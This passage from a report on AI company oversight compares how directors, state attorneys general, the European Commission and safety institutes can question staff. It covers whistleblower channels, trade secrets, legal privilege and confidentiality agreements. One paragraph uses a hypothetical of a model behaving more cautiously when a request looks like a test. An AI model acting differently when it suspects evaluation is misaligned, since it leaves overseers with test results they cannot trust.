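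| Chair of OpenAI's safety committee | None specified in the observer terms | Through the committee or the Foundation's board | Sees what the company's directors see |
| California's attorney general | Can subpoena testimony; no private interviews under SB 53 | Can hire them for an investigation, but not send them into a company under SB 53 | Needs grounds to investigate |
| New York officials | No private interviews under the RAISE Act; the attorney general can subpoena in some investigations | Can consult them, without guaranteed access to models | Act takes effect in January 2027 |
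| European Commission | Voluntary contact only under Articles 90 to 92 | Yes, with access to the model | The company writes the answers |
| UK and US institutes | Only if the company agrees | Can use their own, on agreed terms | Company can withdraw |

### Receiving complaints and asking questions

Most of the new legal rights help staff to complain. A complaint reaches an overseer only if an employee recognises a problem, thinks it fits the law's definition and is willing to take the risk. A researcher who noticed that a model was more cautious when a request looked like a test might not report it, because it would be hard to honestly call that pattern a specific and substantial danger. But if a director asked the researcher which recent result was the most surprising, the researcher would probably mention it.

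Questions have a different weakness in that the overseer has to ask them. A busy director may not do so for a year, whereas staff can file a complaint without being asked. The two can work well together. In the earlier example, 8 of 40 researchers shared a concern, and a director who interviewed 6 at random had a 48 per cent chance of hearing it. If each of the 8 also has a 5 per cent chance of filing a complaint, the chance of at least one complaint is 1 − 0.95⁸, or 34 per cent. With both channels, the director's chance of hearing the concern rises to about 66 per cent, provided that neither channel affects the other.

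Boards can already ask questions, so they have little need for a new right. Regulators are in a weaker position because, although an official can ask a researcher to talk, SB 53 protects the researcher only for disclosing certain kinds of information. If the researcher describes a test that merely seems weak, the company may be able to treat that as a breach of confidentiality. A modest change to the law would protect staff who answer an official's questions in good faith, whatever information they disclose.

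### Secrets, lawyers and confidentiality agreements

Trade secrets are a smaller obstacle for directors than for anyone else, because directors are entitled to see them and must keep them confidential. US federal law protects a person who reveals a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. It doesn't protect a researcher who has doubts but doesn't suspect a violation. Under SB 53, developers may remove trade secrets from the safety documents they publish, but they must describe the kind of information they removed and keep the full version for five years. The EU AI Act requires officials and appointed experts to keep what they learn confidential.

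Companies can withhold more under legal privilege, which protects communications between a client and a lawyer. If a company's lawyers commission an inquiry into a failed test, the company may refuse to give officials the report. But an official can still ask the researcher what the test found, because the US Supreme Court held in Upjohn v. United States (1981) that privilege covers what employees tell the company's lawyers but not the underlying facts. Directors can normally read the lawyers' advice as well, since Delaware courts treat them as joint clients. Under Kalisman v. Friedman (Delaware Court of Chancery, 2013), the company can withhold the advice once a director has openly become its adversary, or if the board has set up a special committee with its own lawyer. A director gathering evidence against a chief executive should therefore get the records before the dispute becomes open.

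Confidentiality agreements probably silence more people than either of these, because few employees know exactly what the exceptions are. In May 2024 journalists revealed that OpenAI had told departing staff they could lose shares they had already earned unless they promised not to criticise the company. OpenAI apologised and released them from the promise. That July, whistleblowers asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to investigate other OpenAI agreements, which they said required staff to get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities. OpenAI said its policy protected employees' rights to make protected disclosures.

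A board can remove much of this uncertainty without waiting for legislators. It can have the company add a sentence to every employment contract saying that staff may, without asking permission, answer any question from a director or from an official responsible for AI safety.
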